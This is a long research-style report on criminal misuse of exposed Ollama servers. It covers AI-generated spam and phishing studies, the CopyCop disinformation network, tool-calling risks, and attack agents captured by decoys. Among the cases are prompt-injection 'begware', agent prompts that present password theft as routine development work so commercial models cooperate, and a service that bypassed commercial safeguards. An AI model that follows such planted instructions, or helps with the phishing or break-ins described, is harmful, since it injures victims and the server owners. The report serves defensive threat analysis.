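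The main advantages of a hijacked server over a cheap laptop are speed and, on the few hosts with good hardware, a larger model. A criminal could rent the same hardware, but would usually have to open an account and pay for it. If the hijacked model can also act on the internet, its traffic may appear to come from the owner's home.

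## Spam, phishing and disinformation

For spam, phishing and disinformation, the three uses that the January warning named, a hijacked model provides only the text. The hijacker has to find everything else elsewhere.

| Use | What the model supplies | What the criminal must still obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | Many different wordings of one sales pitch, in any language the model handles | Email addresses, sending servers that other mail systems accept, fresh domains, a way to take payment |
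| Phishing | A believable message that works in details about the recipient | Those details, an address to write to, a plausible sender's domain, a fake page that collects passwords |
| Disinformation | Articles, posts and translations | Websites, social media accounts, forged evidence, people who will spread the story |

### Spam

Filters catch much spam because spammers send the same message to many people. A filter can compute a short fingerprint for each email, which is the same for identical emails. Once enough people report one copy, the filter blocks every email with that fingerprint. Looser fingerprints also match copies with small changes, so swapping in a few synonyms may not help the spammer. A language model can write a new pitch for each recipient, with different sentences in a different order, and the emails may have too little in common to match.

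Other filters score each word by how much more often it has appeared in spam than in ordinary email. Suppose a message contains ten words that are each twice as common in spam. If the filter treats the words as independent, they multiply the odds that the message is spam by about 1,000 (two to the tenth power). If a language model rewrites the message and replaces eight of them with neutral words, the remaining two multiply the odds by only four.

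Filters also check which server sent the message, whether that server has permission to send for the domain in the "From" line, how old the domain is and where the links lead. Rewriting the text changes none of this. If 100,000 differently worded messages link to one shop, a filter can stop them by blocking the shop's web address.

Spammers were already using AI heavily by the spring of 2025, about when SentinelOne and Censys began counting exposed hosts. *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025) describes a study by Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the email security company Barracuda. The researchers analysed hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that Barracuda had caught, and estimated that AI had generated at least 51% of the spam in April 2025. Since nobody can be certain whether a model wrote a particular email,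 they used three AI-text detectors, which they calibrated on emails from before ChatGPT's release that people almost certainly wrote.

For business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a manager or supplier to get a payment, their estimate was only about 14%, probably because writing to a single finance department takes just a few messages, so a model saves little work.

Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) describes the AI-written emails as more formal than the others, with fewer grammatical mistakes. Some were reworded versions of the same message, and attackers appeared to be testing which wordings got past filters and drew more clicks. According to CybersecAsia, the researchers found that AI had refined the emails' content without changing the attackers' overall tactics much.

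The 51% figure covers only spam that Barracuda caught. If AI rewriting helps spam escape filters, a larger share of the spam that got through was AI-written, and the true figure was higher. The figure could also be too high, because people's own writing may have changed since ChatGPT appeared, and the detectors could misclassify some of it as AI text. The estimate is more than a year and a half old, so it is probably too low for late 2026.

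None of this shows where the models ran. CybersecAsia notes that the researchers could see an email's content but not how it was made. The email would look the same whether the spammer used a commercial chatbot, a home computer or a stranger's server. The study does show that spammers had found a plentiful source of AI text before anyone publicized the 175,000 open hosts.

### Phishing

A phishing email works only if the recipient acts, such as by clicking a link and typing in a password. Generic phishing sends everyone the same message, while spear phishing tailors each message to its recipient, which used to require a person to research and write every email. If a small open-weight model can do that work, a phisher could use an exposed host to tailor messages, which a spammer with one product to sell does not need to do.

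Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) tested this on 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. They used only open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and ran them with Ollama, a set-up much like the one a hijacker would find on many exposed hosts. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where two of the team work, announced that they would present the study at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2026.

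The team's program searched the web for each employee's email address and downloaded the first five pages it found. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters picked out the passages about that person, and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model turned them into a short profile. Phi-4, a Microsoft model of the same size, chose the most suitable sender from a set of invented identities, such as a conference organiser. A second copy of Phi-4, which the team had retrained for the purpose, wrote the email. The program found public information about 4,010 people, and processing them took about 50 hours on one data-centre graphics card.

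Of the 3,310 intended recipients of these personalised emails, 330 (10.0%) clicked the link. People clicked much less often on two generic emails, at 4.1% for a fake password reset that the university had used in earlier training and 3.7% for an invented staff survey that GPT-4o wrote. A senior researcher also wrote 100 personalised emails, spending five minutes on research and two minutes on writing for each, and 24 people clicked. With so few recipients, the human writer's true rate could be from about 17% to 34%, but even the lower end is well above the models' rate.

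The models' higher volume of emails made up for this. At the human writer's rate, 330 clicks would take about 1,360 emails and 160 hours of skilled work.

Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation almost tripled the click rate, but their control groups suggest a smaller effect. Most recipients of the generic emails were employees about whom the program had found nothing online, and they may have differed in other ways, such as rarely using their accounts. The team also sent generic emails to control groups totalling about 600 people who did have public information. In these groups, click rates averaged about 6.8% for the GPT-4o survey and about 4.9% for the password reset. Compared with these similar recipients, people who received personalised emails were about one and a half to two times as likely to click. Each control group had only about 100 people, so this estimate is also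 rough.

More information about a person did not lead to more clicks. Recipients with short or medium-length profiles clicked about 12% of the time, compared with about 6% for those with the longest profiles, which was hardly more than for a generic email. The team compared the profiles with the emails and found that the models reused fewer of the facts from long profiles and drifted further from the subject. People with a large public presence may also be more used to unsolicited invitations.

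The study is good evidence that models small enough for an exposed host can produce effective phishing, but in early tests the smaller models often failed to write well-structured emails. The team solved this by retraining Phi-4 on examples generated by GPT-4o, a commercial model. An exposed host would be unlikely to have a model retrained this way already. A hijacker would have to accept worse emails or prepare such a model and install it on the host, and someone able to do that could probably run the model at home.

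The test conditions also differed from a real attack. The university warned its staff in advance of a phishing exercise, which probably lowered the click rates, but it also set its spam filter to let the emails through. The experiment ended at the click, whereas a criminal would still need the victim to enter a password on a convincing page and perhaps approve a second login step.

#### Studies of commercial models

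Other recent experiments used commercial models. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) divided 101 participants into four groups. The click rate was 12% in the control group, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails and 56% for AI emails that a person had helped with. The AI program's profiles of its targets were accurate in 88% of cases.

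The journal published these results in June 2026, but the team's summary, *Human study on AI spear phishing campaigns*, links to a version from December 2024 and names the models as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 25 people, and one click would change a group's rate by about four percentage points. The AI and the experts could therefore differ in effectiveness even though their scores were equal.

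The result did differ from that of an earlier laboratory experiment by Heiding and others, which Czybik and colleagues summarise. In that experiment, emails written by GPT-4 had click rates of up to 44%, while those written by people using psychological techniques had rates of up to 79%.

Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, looked more closely at which details make a message believable. They asked 180 working adults in the United States to judge emails that GPT-4o had written about them. The simplest emails mentioned only the person's workplace. More detailed versions added the person's name and job title, then their responsibilities, and finally a colleague's name and a shared project. The participants knew that every email was fake and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

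With each added level of detail, the odds that someone would choose to open the link rose by 28%, roughly doubling over the three steps from the simplest emails to the most detailed. Participants' ratings of how convincing the emails were rose by only about seven points out of 100. Accurate details helped, but wrong or vague ones made people suspicious, as did requests that arrived through an unusual channel. Small models are more likely to get details wrong, for example by confusing two people with similar names or inventing a project.

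The participants had supplied the details themselves, including the colleague and the project. An outsider would seldom find those through a web search and might need access to someone's mailbox. Participants' statements about what they would do are also weaker evidence than actual clicks. Researchers often rely on such judgements because sending tailored phishing emails to real people is hard to justify. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), which had people rate AI-written emails and real phishing emails, cites "substantial ethical concerns" about testing the emails on the individuals they targeted.

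| Study | Participants | Models | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 university employees | Open-weight, 3 to 14 billion parameters | Clicks on real emails | 10.0% for personalised AI emails, 24.2% for personalised human ones, about 4% for generic ones |
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 people | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Clicks on real emails | 54% for AI, 54% for human experts, 12% for the control group |
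| Francia and colleagues | 180 US workers | GPT-4o | Stated intention to click | Odds up 28% with each level of detail |

The gap between 10% and 54% is weak evidence of a difference between the models, because the two experiments had different recipients, messages and conditions, and even the human expert in the Braunschweig study reached only 24%.

#### Whether filters catch AI-written phishing

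In a separate test, Czybik and colleagues ran their emails through the university's commercial filter, which flagged one out of 3,949. *PiMRef* (2025) reports that AI-written spear phishing escaped almost all the detectors tested, and explains that such emails need not follow a pattern or template.

*A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026), however, reports that a detector trained only on traditional phishing and harmless emails achieved an F1 score of 91% on 333 AI-written spear phishing emails. The F1 score falls both when a detector misses phishing and when it raises false alarms. This result suggests that AI-written phishing emails still share something with older ones, perhaps because they ask for the same things.

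The commercial filter's failure is probably the better guide to what reaches an inbox. A filter in daily use handles far more genuine mail than phishing, so it has to keep false alarms much rarer than a laboratory test requires. But this filter failed to detect the emails by their content, in an experiment the university had approved. A criminal who sends thousands of emails from a few new domains gives a filter more evidence. Czybik and colleagues acknowledge that a filter could have used the names of their invented senders to block the whole campaign reliably.

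### Disinformation

CopyCop, a covert Russian network, is the best-documented influence operation with its own open-weight models. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), by the threat intelligence company Recorded Future, counts over 300 websites that the network created in the first nine months of that year. Most posed as local news outlets in countries such as France, Germany and the United States, and others posed as political parties or fact-checkers. Recorded Future believes that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs the sites with support from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

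Several pieces of evidence suggest that the network ran models on its own servers. In an interview with French media, Dougan showed a script that restarted Ollama. One of his web addresses led to a login page for a chat program for self-hosted models. The Washington Post and the US Treasury have reported that the GRU paid for his AI servers. Dougan also gave a motive at a meeting in Moscow in January 2025, where he complained that Western models were too biased to be much use for spreading Russian news.

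Recorded Future thinks CopyCop probably used one of two "uncensored" versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. This identification is less certain because it rests on Dougan's description, the popularity of the two versions and a training cutoff date in the model's output. If it is right, CopyCop used a model of a size common on exposed hosts for a purpose that the January warning describes.

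The small model's mistakes exposed the network. One article about a supposed Russian attack plan ended with the words "this rewrite aims to provide a clear and concise summary". Other articles contained statements that the instructions were unclear. Recorded Future suggests that removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions, which would explain some of these errors. Careless publishing must also have contributed, because anyone who read the articles before publication could have deleted these passages.

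#### Output and audience

According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets*, the CopyCop network published over 19,000 articles a month in 2024. If an article takes 1,000 tokens and a machine generates 50 tokens a second, the speed assumed earlier for one exposed host, a month's output takes less than four and a half days. CopyCop would need only one modest computer of its own, so access to thousands of strangers' servers would add little.

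Few people seem to have noticed most of the articles. Of 35 new websites aimed at Americans, only six had published the network's own invented stories or been mentioned on social media by the time Recorded Future published its findings. The other 29 were republishing real news that a model had rewritten. Recorded Future could find no mention anywhere of one French site that posed as a royalist party.

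Recorded Future nevertheless rates CopyCop's impact as significant, because its targeted stories regularly get high engagement on social media. Besides generated text, those stories rely heavily on deepfake videos, forged documents and interviews with fake whistleblowers, and on pro-Russian influencers to spread them. In one case, two influencers posted an identical script within 20 minutes of each other while promoting stories about Moldova from an allied Russian organisation. The rewritten news mainly makes a website look established until the network needs the site.

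The model lets the network produce more text in more languages, which by 2025 included Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. The network still has to register hundreds of domains, pay for hosting and recruit people with an audience, because a hijacked model server provides none of these.

The campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, which went ahead after ChatGPT refused to plan it, may be a second example of self-hosting. Its operators had a source of text but almost no audience.

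### Whether anyone has traced a campaign to a hijacked server

As of early December 2026, no known public investigation has traced a spam, phishing or disinformation campaign to a hijacked self-hosted model server. In the documented cases, the campaign's operators used either a commercial service or their own machines.

| Where the model ran | Spam and phishing | Disinformation |
|---|---|---|
| A commercial service | Phishing emails that OpenAI found users drafting, and the Cambodian romance scams | The two China-linked campaigns about US data centres and tariffs |
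| The operators' own computers | Shown to work by Czybik and colleagues' experiment | CopyCop, and possibly the campaign against Takaichi |
| A stranger's exposed server | No documented campaign | No documented campaign |

In the phishing case in the table, from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, users asked ChatGPT for persuasive emails to academics and people in industry, in several languages and with subject lines and a style that suited local customs. They needed good writing for a limited number of targets, and a leading commercial model writes better than a small one.

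Criminals' claims about where a model runs are not always reliable. Google reports that Xanthorox, an underground service, claimed to be an independent model but relied on commercial services whose safeguards its operators had bypassed. A phishing email from one of its customers might therefore look like evidence of self-hosting even though a commercial provider's model wrote it.

SentinelOne inferred the three uses by analogy with the misuse of commercial services. The analogy is a reasonable guide to what could happen but a weaker guide to what will, because the people in those cases had chosen commercial services.

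#### What the decoys recorded

Decoy servers provide some evidence that such use is uncommon. Elzer and colleagues sorted the prompts that their decoys received in the summer of 2026 and needed no category for spam, phishing or political content. They recorded 4,378 distinct prompts through Ollama's main text-generation interface, and all but 173 were sums or strings of letters to reverse. A phishing program like the one in the Braunschweig study would stand out in such a log, because it puts a different person's details into every request and so sends thousands of distinct prompts.

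Visitors asked the decoys to download models altered to remove refusals 501 times and sent 165 text-generation requests naming such models, but hardly any of the prompts asked for anything harmful. Elzer and colleagues call the number of harmful prompts remarkably low by comparison. A phisher might not need an altered model, since a request for a polite reminder to renew a password looks innocent.

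The closest thing to spam in the logs was a set of 27 requests that Elzer and colleagues call "begware". The sender tried to instruct the model to ask its own users for a bitcoin donation, supposedly as thanks for finding a flaw in their system. This trick needs no mailing lists or sending servers, because the model's owner is the audience. The target was a decoy, and there is no evidence that anyone has paid.

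The decoys recorded no bulk writing, but this is limited evidence because they had no model behind them to keep a spammer interested. Other decoys did record visitors doing more than testing. Zenity Labs, for example, saw operators setting up or running hacking tools. This makes it somewhat less likely that bulk writing is common but has gone unnoticed.

#### Why tracing is difficult

A phishing email carries a record of the mail servers that handled it. The hijacked server that generated the text isn't among them, because the criminal obtained the text before sending the email from somewhere else. An investigator who starts from a victim's inbox can therefore trace the email to the sending server, and perhaps to the criminal, without learning that someone else's computer generated the text.

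Starting from the model server is no easier, because Ollama keeps no request log by default and scans don't show what visitors ask for. Even an owner with full logs would see requests for ordinary-looking emails and couldn't tell whether anyone sent them.

The evidence is therefore split between people who have no reason to contact one another. The best chance of connecting it is probably a mistake by the criminal, such as leaving a list of servers on a computer that the police later seize. The criminal might also send work to a monitored server, as happened with the attack program that Sysdig captured.

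Criminals could therefore be using exposed hosts this way unnoticed. Such use is still more likely rare than widespread, because the text is the cheapest part of spam, phishing and disinformation.

A decoy with a working model could provide better evidence. Elzer and colleagues suggest adding a small model to future versions, which would keep visitors engaged beyond the first test question. Researchers could then search archives of reported spam and phishing for text the decoy had produced. But they would be helping to write real phishing emails unless they altered the answers, for example by making every link harmless, and a careful criminal would notice the changes.

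## Tool use, attack agents and borrowed internet addresses

SentinelOne and Censys rated what SentinelOne calls "excessive agency" as the greatest danger, above bulk text. It arises when a model can act as well as write and nobody controls who gives it instructions. Over 48% of the hosts, or about 84,000, advertised tool calling, which according to the report's summary enables them to run code and interact with outside systems. If so, a stranger could make tens of thousands of other people's computers do these things, but whether the summary is right depends on which computer carries out a tool call.

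### Where a tool call runs

Ollama's *Tool calling*, a page of the software's documentation, gives the example of someone who asks a model for the temperature in New York. The exchange has four steps:

1. The caller's program sends the question, together with a description of a tool that looks up the temperature in a given city.
2. The model replies with a structured request to use that tool for New York.
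3. The caller's program runs the tool and gets a result of 22°C.
4. The program sends the result to the model, along with the conversation so far, and the model writes its answer.

The tool is a few lines of code in the caller's program, and the Ollama server receives only a description of it. In a longer example on the same page, the model must calculate (11434 + 12341) × 412. It can request an addition, receive 23,775 and then request a multiplication, and the caller's computer does both calculations. HexDocs' *Tool Use (Function Calling)*, the documentation for a separate program that connects to Ollama, describes these requests as function calls "that your code executes".

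On an open server, the stranger is the caller. If a stranger describes a tool that deletes files and tells the model to use it, the model may well reply with a request to delete files. That reply goes only to a program on the stranger's own computer, so the owner's files are not affected.

Someone who connects an agent to a stranger's model may be taking the greater risk. In the coding session that reached a decoy described by SANS ISC, the assistant sent it the session history, the contents of the user's folders and a list of the tools on the user's machine. The decoy did not request any tool calls, but a malicious server could have. Discussing the case on a SANS podcast, Ullrich warned about connecting agents to models that their users do not own or have permission to use.

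### What the 48% figure counts

SentinelOne based the figure on the capabilities that the hosts returned for their models. Ollama's *Show model details* documents a request for this information. The caller names a model and receives its family, size and quantization, along with a list of capabilities, which the documentation defines as "supported features". In the example, the list for a Gemma model with 8 billion parameters contains "completion", "thinking" and "vision". The documented reply has no field for tools that the owner has connected.

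The "tools" label therefore describes the model, not the machine. An owner who downloads a model that supports tool calling adds a computer to the 48%, even if the model is only used to write text. One add-on library for Ollama, documented in *Module*, assigns the labels using only a model's name and family. It labels Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 models, the three most common families on the exposed hosts, as able to call tools. This may be wrong for a particular model, but the method could not work at all if the label depended on what each owner had connected.

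SentinelOne draws a stronger conclusion about the 38% of hosts (about 66,500) that showed both the "completion" and "tools" labels, describing them as "wired to interface with external software, APIs, or file systems". But "completion" means only that a model can generate text. Together, the labels mean that a model can generate text and write tool requests, which is no better evidence than "tools" alone that the host is connected to anything.

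The 48% is best read as an upper limit on the hosts where a model could operate tools through Ollama's tool-calling feature. For a stranger to make one of these hosts act, the owner must also have connected a tool, and the stranger must be able to reach the program that runs it. The published results don't show whether either condition is met, and the number of hosts that meet both is probably far below 84,000. This limit doesn't account for agent programs that look for commands in a model's ordinary text and can therefore work with models that lack the label.

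Censys could probably produce a better estimate without sending any prompts. Its scanners record the other services on each host, so it could count the Ollama hosts that also run an open program for operating tools.

### Set-ups in which a server can act

Tools run on the owner's side when the owner has put another program between the users and the model. That program calls Ollama and carries out the model's requests, which is dangerous if strangers can reach the program.

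A common example is a chatbot that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to answer questions from a company's documents. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar numbers. The program converts each question in the same way, finds the closest passages and pastes them into the prompt. If the chatbot has no login, an outsider could ask it which passwords or keys the company's documents mention. RAG doesn't need tool calling, so some of these systems may fall outside the 48%.

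SentinelOne found hosts that offered a chat model alongside an embedding model, which suggests that their owners were using RAG, but it does not say how many. The pairing also does not show that outsiders could reach the documents. The documents and the program that searches them are separate from Ollama, and the program may be closed to outsiders even when Ollama is open. A stranger who connects directly to Ollama reaches the same model without the pasted passages, so if asked for the project roadmap, the model could only make one up. The main exception is confidential information that the owner has written into a stored system prompt, because Ollama shows stored prompts to anyone who requests them.

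Agent platforms carry a more serious risk. Flowise, for example, lets people build agents by linking components on a screen, then runs them on its own server with the passwords and keys they need. The security company Sekoia set up a decoy Flowise server, and an attacker stole its credentials and tried to misuse its AI agent. SentinelOne fears this kind of attack, but it counted a different kind of software.

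An MCP server also runs tools itself. An attacker who finds one without a login doesn't need a model, because any program can send the server a tool request. A separate campaign was seeking these servers in January, and Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes them as points from which an intruder could move to other systems.

| What the stranger can reach | Where the tools or searches run | What the stranger could do |
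|---|---|---|
| Ollama alone | On the stranger's computer | Get text and tool requests from the model |
| A chatbot connected to documents | On the owner's system | Get answers that reveal the documents |
| An agent platform such as Flowise | On the owner's server | Act with the owner's passwords and keys |
| An MCP server | On the MCP server | Use its files, databases or commands directly |

A stranger who can reach only Ollama may still be able to use the owner's tools indirectly. The stranger can delete models and add others, and so could replace the model that the owner's private agent relies on. The agent would then carry out any tool requests from the replacement model that its permissions allowed.

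### Identity laundering

SentinelOne also warns of "identity laundering", in which attackers send malicious traffic through other people's computers so that it seems to come from those computers. Many online services judge visitors partly by their internet address. They tend to distrust data-centre addresses, which bots often use, and to trust home internet addresses, which usually belong to people. Between a third and a little over half of the exposed hosts were on home or telecom networks, and those hosts' addresses would be useful for creating fake accounts or trying stolen passwords.

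An attacker can use a server's internet address only if the server connects to a website the attacker chooses and sends what the attacker wants. In most cases the server must also pass back the website's reply, which the attacker needs for tasks such as logging in to an account. When Ollama answers a prompt, it only sends text back to the person who asked. If that person then posts the text on a website, the post comes from their own address, not the server's.

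A visitor can tell Ollama to download a model from a particular address, and the machine at that address will see the connection come from the owner's computer. TechRadar's *Hackers are going after top LLM services by cracking misconfigured proxies* describes one of the campaigns that GreyNoise recorded in the winter as an attempt to trick servers into "phoning home" in a similar way. But a download request is of little use for hiding other activity, because the visitor chooses the destination but controls little of what Ollama sends, and so cannot use the request to fill in a registration form or write a comment.

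A server signed in to Ollama's cloud hides a stranger better, but only from Ollama, because the cloud service receives the stranger's prompt from the owner's address and under the owner's account. Visitors to the hobbyist decoy described by Kaspersky similarly tried to reach Anthropic's models through it. Hiding from an AI company in this way helps a stranger avoid a ban, but it doesn't hide them from a bank whose website they attack.

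SentinelOne says an attacker could also target the 22% of hosts whose models can interpret images by hiding instructions in a picture. The model might follow them and use a tool to send traffic from the owner's home. A stranger who can already send prompts to the model has no need to hide instructions this way. The method makes sense when the owner's own software feeds outside images to the model, for example to sort incoming documents, and also gives the model a tool that can contact other websites. Such a server would be at risk even if it were closed to the internet, so the number of exposed hosts is a poor guide to how many people are vulnerable.

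An attacker who wants general use of a victim's internet address needs either malware on the machine or an open agent whose tools include a web browser or command line. The malware could work on any home computer, whether or not it runs a language model. Criminals already sell access to home connections as "residential proxies", so open model servers would add to an existing supply. SentinelOne describes identity laundering as an opportunity but does not report a case of it.

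### The tool that Sysdig watched

The 48% figure is a reasonable guide to how many servers could help run an attacker's agent, but a poor guide to how many can take actions themselves. The attacker's own computer supplies the agent's tools, and the hijacked model's output directs their use. The 26% of hosts with models trained to reason in steps are better suited to planning long tasks.

Sysdig watched someone use an open server in this way on 12 and 14 June 2026. Clark reports four sessions, about 15 hours in total, from four addresses at two Indian internet providers. Clark attributes them to one person or group because the software and the targets were the same.

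The software, which Sysdig calls VAPT after an industry abbreviation for security testing, split a break-in into separate jobs. The model identified the programs running on a target, matched them to known flaws, drafted a way to test a flaw, and searched captured files for passwords. A controlling stage coordinated these jobs until the software could run commands on the target. The model returned each answer in a fixed format so that ordinary code could read and act on it. The software used the password search most, well over a hundred times.

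One version of the controller allowed the model only to propose attacks, and separate code checked whether each one had worked. This matters for exposed hosts because most run small models that make many mistakes. A small model is more likely to complete a narrow task with a fixed answer format than a whole break-in, and the checking code can discard its wrong guesses. The design may explain why three of the four open-weight models the software requested had 8 billion parameters or fewer, although Sysdig gives no success rates.

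Clark could see that the software was still in development. During the first day, its author added jobs and rewrote others, one of them twice. Two days later, the first requests already included all the additions. Someone who keeps refining a program for hours is probably getting usable answers, so this is better evidence of actual use than a prompt sent to a decoy that cannot reply properly.

Every target Sysdig saw was on a private network. Some were invented applications that the author had apparently set up for practice, and others had addresses that match those of HackTheBox, a service where people train in hacking legally. Sysdig acknowledges that the tool could have a legitimate purpose. The instructions repeatedly described the work as authorised. Clark reads this as a way to keep the model cooperative, but it would be sensible to write this whether or not the work was authorised.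 A student or a professional tester could have produced everything Sysdig captured. The best evidence of wrongdoing is the use of someone else's server, which Clark calls illegal whatever the tool was for.

If the software had attacked real companies, they would probably have seen traffic from its author's connection or proxy, not from the Ollama server. The server's owner would have noticed only a busy machine. In May, Sysdig had documented another attacker whose agent started from one software flaw and reached an internal database in four moves. The model ran somewhere Sysdig could not see, so nobody can say whether it was stolen.

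### The agent that Symantec captured

The agent that Symantec described on 21 October 2026 had a clearly criminal purpose. Poireault (2026), in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, reports that a decoy posing as an unprotected AI service had captured its full instructions in the summer. The agent was supposed to find new targets, break into them, steal databases and passwords, and install software that mines cryptocurrency for the attacker. It could take up to 100,000 steps without human approval.

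The request described about 74 tools, including some for managing a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. As in the Sysdig case, the tools belonged to the attacker. Symantec's researchers call the model "a reasoning engine that plans and drives the attack", while the attacker's software, not the decoy, does the scanning, break-ins and mining on other people's machines.

The limit of 100,000 steps is better evidence of the operators' ambition than of the agent's performance. If each step used 20,000 tokens, as in the earlier cost example, a full run would use 2 billion tokens and cost $200 on a cheap small model or $10,000 on a leading commercial one. A single exposed host writing 200 tokens per step at 50 tokens a second would need more than four and a half days, plus the time to process the instructions at every step. The operators therefore had a much stronger financial reason to steal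 model use than a spammer would.

The attackers probably wanted more than a small open-weight model. The agent's targets included gateways to companies' paid accounts as well as self-hosted servers. Markovic reports that its instructions had a section meant to get commercial models to cooperate by presenting the theft of secrets as routine development work.

A day later, a request from another address asked the decoy's model to decode a hidden command. The command was a script that installs mining software, conceals it and erases the machine's logs. It seemed to target servers that manage cameras. Markovic describes the address as "rotated", which implies that the same operators were using it, but the coverage gives little evidence of this beyond the timing.

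This request is more relevant to SentinelOne's scenario than the other one. The sender may have hoped that the model could run the script on its own server's command line. On a plain Ollama server, the model could only have written out the decoded text. The request could also have come from an agent that was already running on a hacked camera server and was using the model to work out its next step. Symantec's decoy captured the script without running it, which leaves both explanations open.

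Such requests were rare. The decoy logged more than 127,000 requests from outside, and most were searches for models, attempts to use stolen keys or probes for configuration files. Poireault also notes that none of the agent's techniques was new. Symantec worries that combining them in one program lets less skilled people attempt a broad campaign.

### Agents built from public tools

The operators Zenity Labs caught on its decoys in March did not need to write their own agent. One directed Strix, a well-known security-testing agent, at a real French auction site. Repeated commands to try again suggest that a person was steering it. Zenity says its sensors blocked the attempt before it made any progress. The site's owner could in theory have hired the operator to test the site, but a professional would be unlikely to send a client's details to a stranger's server.

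Another operator connected a decoy to HexStrike AI, a freely available MCP server that gives a model about 150 hacking tools, but set no target. The MCP server was on the operator's side, so the case also shows that an exposed model can be "connected to tools" its owner does not know about. The third operator used OpenAI's coding assistant with instructions for analysing how websites work, and sent little more than greetings. That session revealed the name of a GitHub account, probably the operator's.

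An agent resends its instructions at every step, so it also needs a host that can take in long prompts. The Strix prompt was 140,000 characters long, or roughly 35,000 tokens. The example in Ollama's documentation sets the model to take in 2,048 tokens at once, about a seventeenth of that prompt. The model can handle up to 131,072 tokens, but a longer setting needs more memory, which a home graphics card may not have.

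| Case | Target | What the evidence establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Zenity Labs, Strix, March 2026 | A French auction site | An attempt on a real target, which Zenity blocked |
| Zenity Labs, HexStrike AI, March 2026 | None | Someone connected hacking tools to a decoy |
| Clark, June 2026 | Private practice systems | About 15 hours of use to develop an attack tool |
| Poireault, on Symantec's capture, summer 2026 | Victims that the agent would find by scanning | Criminal instructions, which the decoy did not carry out |

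### From bulk text to break-ins

The January warning stressed the volume of text that criminals could produce for spam, phishing and disinformation. Since then, the best-documented use of open servers has been planning break-ins. Running an agent costs much more than producing such text, which helps explain this. AI companies also look for and ban attempts to plan break-ins, so an attacker has more to gain from an unmonitored server.

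The difference in use may still be smaller than the evidence suggests. An attack agent reveals its purpose in its first full request, which has to describe its tools and task, but a spammer may test a decoy with a few arithmetic questions and leave without revealing anything. Decoys are therefore better at detecting hackers than spammers, and they have caught too few cases to show how common either use is.

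Attackers are also using AI more in break-ins generally. Symantec's *How AI Revived a Stalled Attack on a U.S. Retailer* describes an intrusion in September 2026. The attackers first typed commands by hand, made mistakes and had their malware blocked. The next day they sent long, error-free scripts that appeared to come from a model, and within minutes they were collecting passwords and moving to other machines. Symantec has investigated dozens of AI-assisted attacks since May, most of them in September. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a move from simple prompting to groups of agents that work on their own. These reports make it more plausible that attackers want stolen models for break-ins, but they do not trace the attacks to hijacked servers.

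When an attack agent uses an open server, this is still hijacking in the milder sense for the server's owner, and the serious harm falls on other people. None of the four cases in the table includes a completed break-in at a real company.

A break-in of this kind could be easier to trace than a phishing email. If the agent runs inside the victim's network, it has to contact the model for every decision, and the network's logs may contain hundreds of connections to the same unfamiliar server. An investigator could follow those connections to the open model and warn its owner.

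## From using the model to controlling the server

A stranger who finds an open Ollama server can ask its model questions. Through the same endpoint, the stranger can also download new models to the server, make altered copies of existing ones, or delete them. Ollama has no separate permission for these changes. An owner who wants to limit outsiders to asking questions has to put the server behind a proxy that blocks all other requests.

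An attacker who can change the models on a server still needs a software flaw or a connected tool to run programs on the machine. Ollama reads a model file as data and does not run it as a program, but a specially made file can exploit a mistake in the code that fetches or reads it, which can let the attacker run programs. Ollama's two best-known flaws are both of this kind, and anyone can supply such a file to an open server.

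### Traces on more than half of the open servers

When someone downloads or creates a model on an Ollama server, the model's name appears in a list that every visitor can see. On 10 November 2026, Rapid7 read the lists on 7,675 open servers. According to Cornelißen, 4,209 of them (54.8%) contained signs of access by outsiders.

| Trace in the model list | Servers | Share of open servers |
|---|---|---|
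| Marker entries, some with the server's own internet address in the name | 3,091 | 40.3% |
| Models fetched from a bare internet address | 1,817 | 23.7% |
| Models fetched through free tunnels or throwaway model stores | 1,721 | 22.4% |
| The names gpt-4o, gpt-4 and claude-3-opus together | 1,190 | 15.5% |
| Names containing a coded path to a file, such as a password file | 55 | 0.7% |

The rows add up to 7,874, so the affected servers had nearly two of these kinds of trace on average.

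A marker entry is a model whose name works as a label. Someone who adds one to a stranger's server and then sees it in the list knows that the server accepts changes. The markers are the best evidence that outsiders changed the servers, because an owner has little reason to add a model with "beacon" in its name. Even if owners had left all the other traces, the markers would mean that outsiders had altered about 40% of the servers.

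The models from bare internet addresses (numbers without a domain name) suggest that visitors were testing whether the servers could reach the outside world. Ollama normally downloads models from its own library, but if a visitor tells it to fetch one from another machine, whoever runs that machine sees the connection arrive. A few of these entries may be innocent, since an owner could keep models on a second computer and fetch them by its address. The false commercial names are even weaker evidence of outside interference, because owners may have chosen them to suit other software.

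Rapid7's scan therefore proves that outsiders altered a large share of open servers, but not that they were criminals. A researcher testing whether servers accept changes could leave the same harmless marker as a criminal compiling a list of targets. GreyNoise and Zenity Labs disagreed about whether researchers or criminals were behind the attempts they saw to make decoys connect to outside addresses. The number of intruders is also unknown, and one person with one script could have left most of the 3,091 sets of markers.

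Some markers dated from June and were still there in November, so the servers' owners had either not noticed them in five months or had noticed and done nothing.

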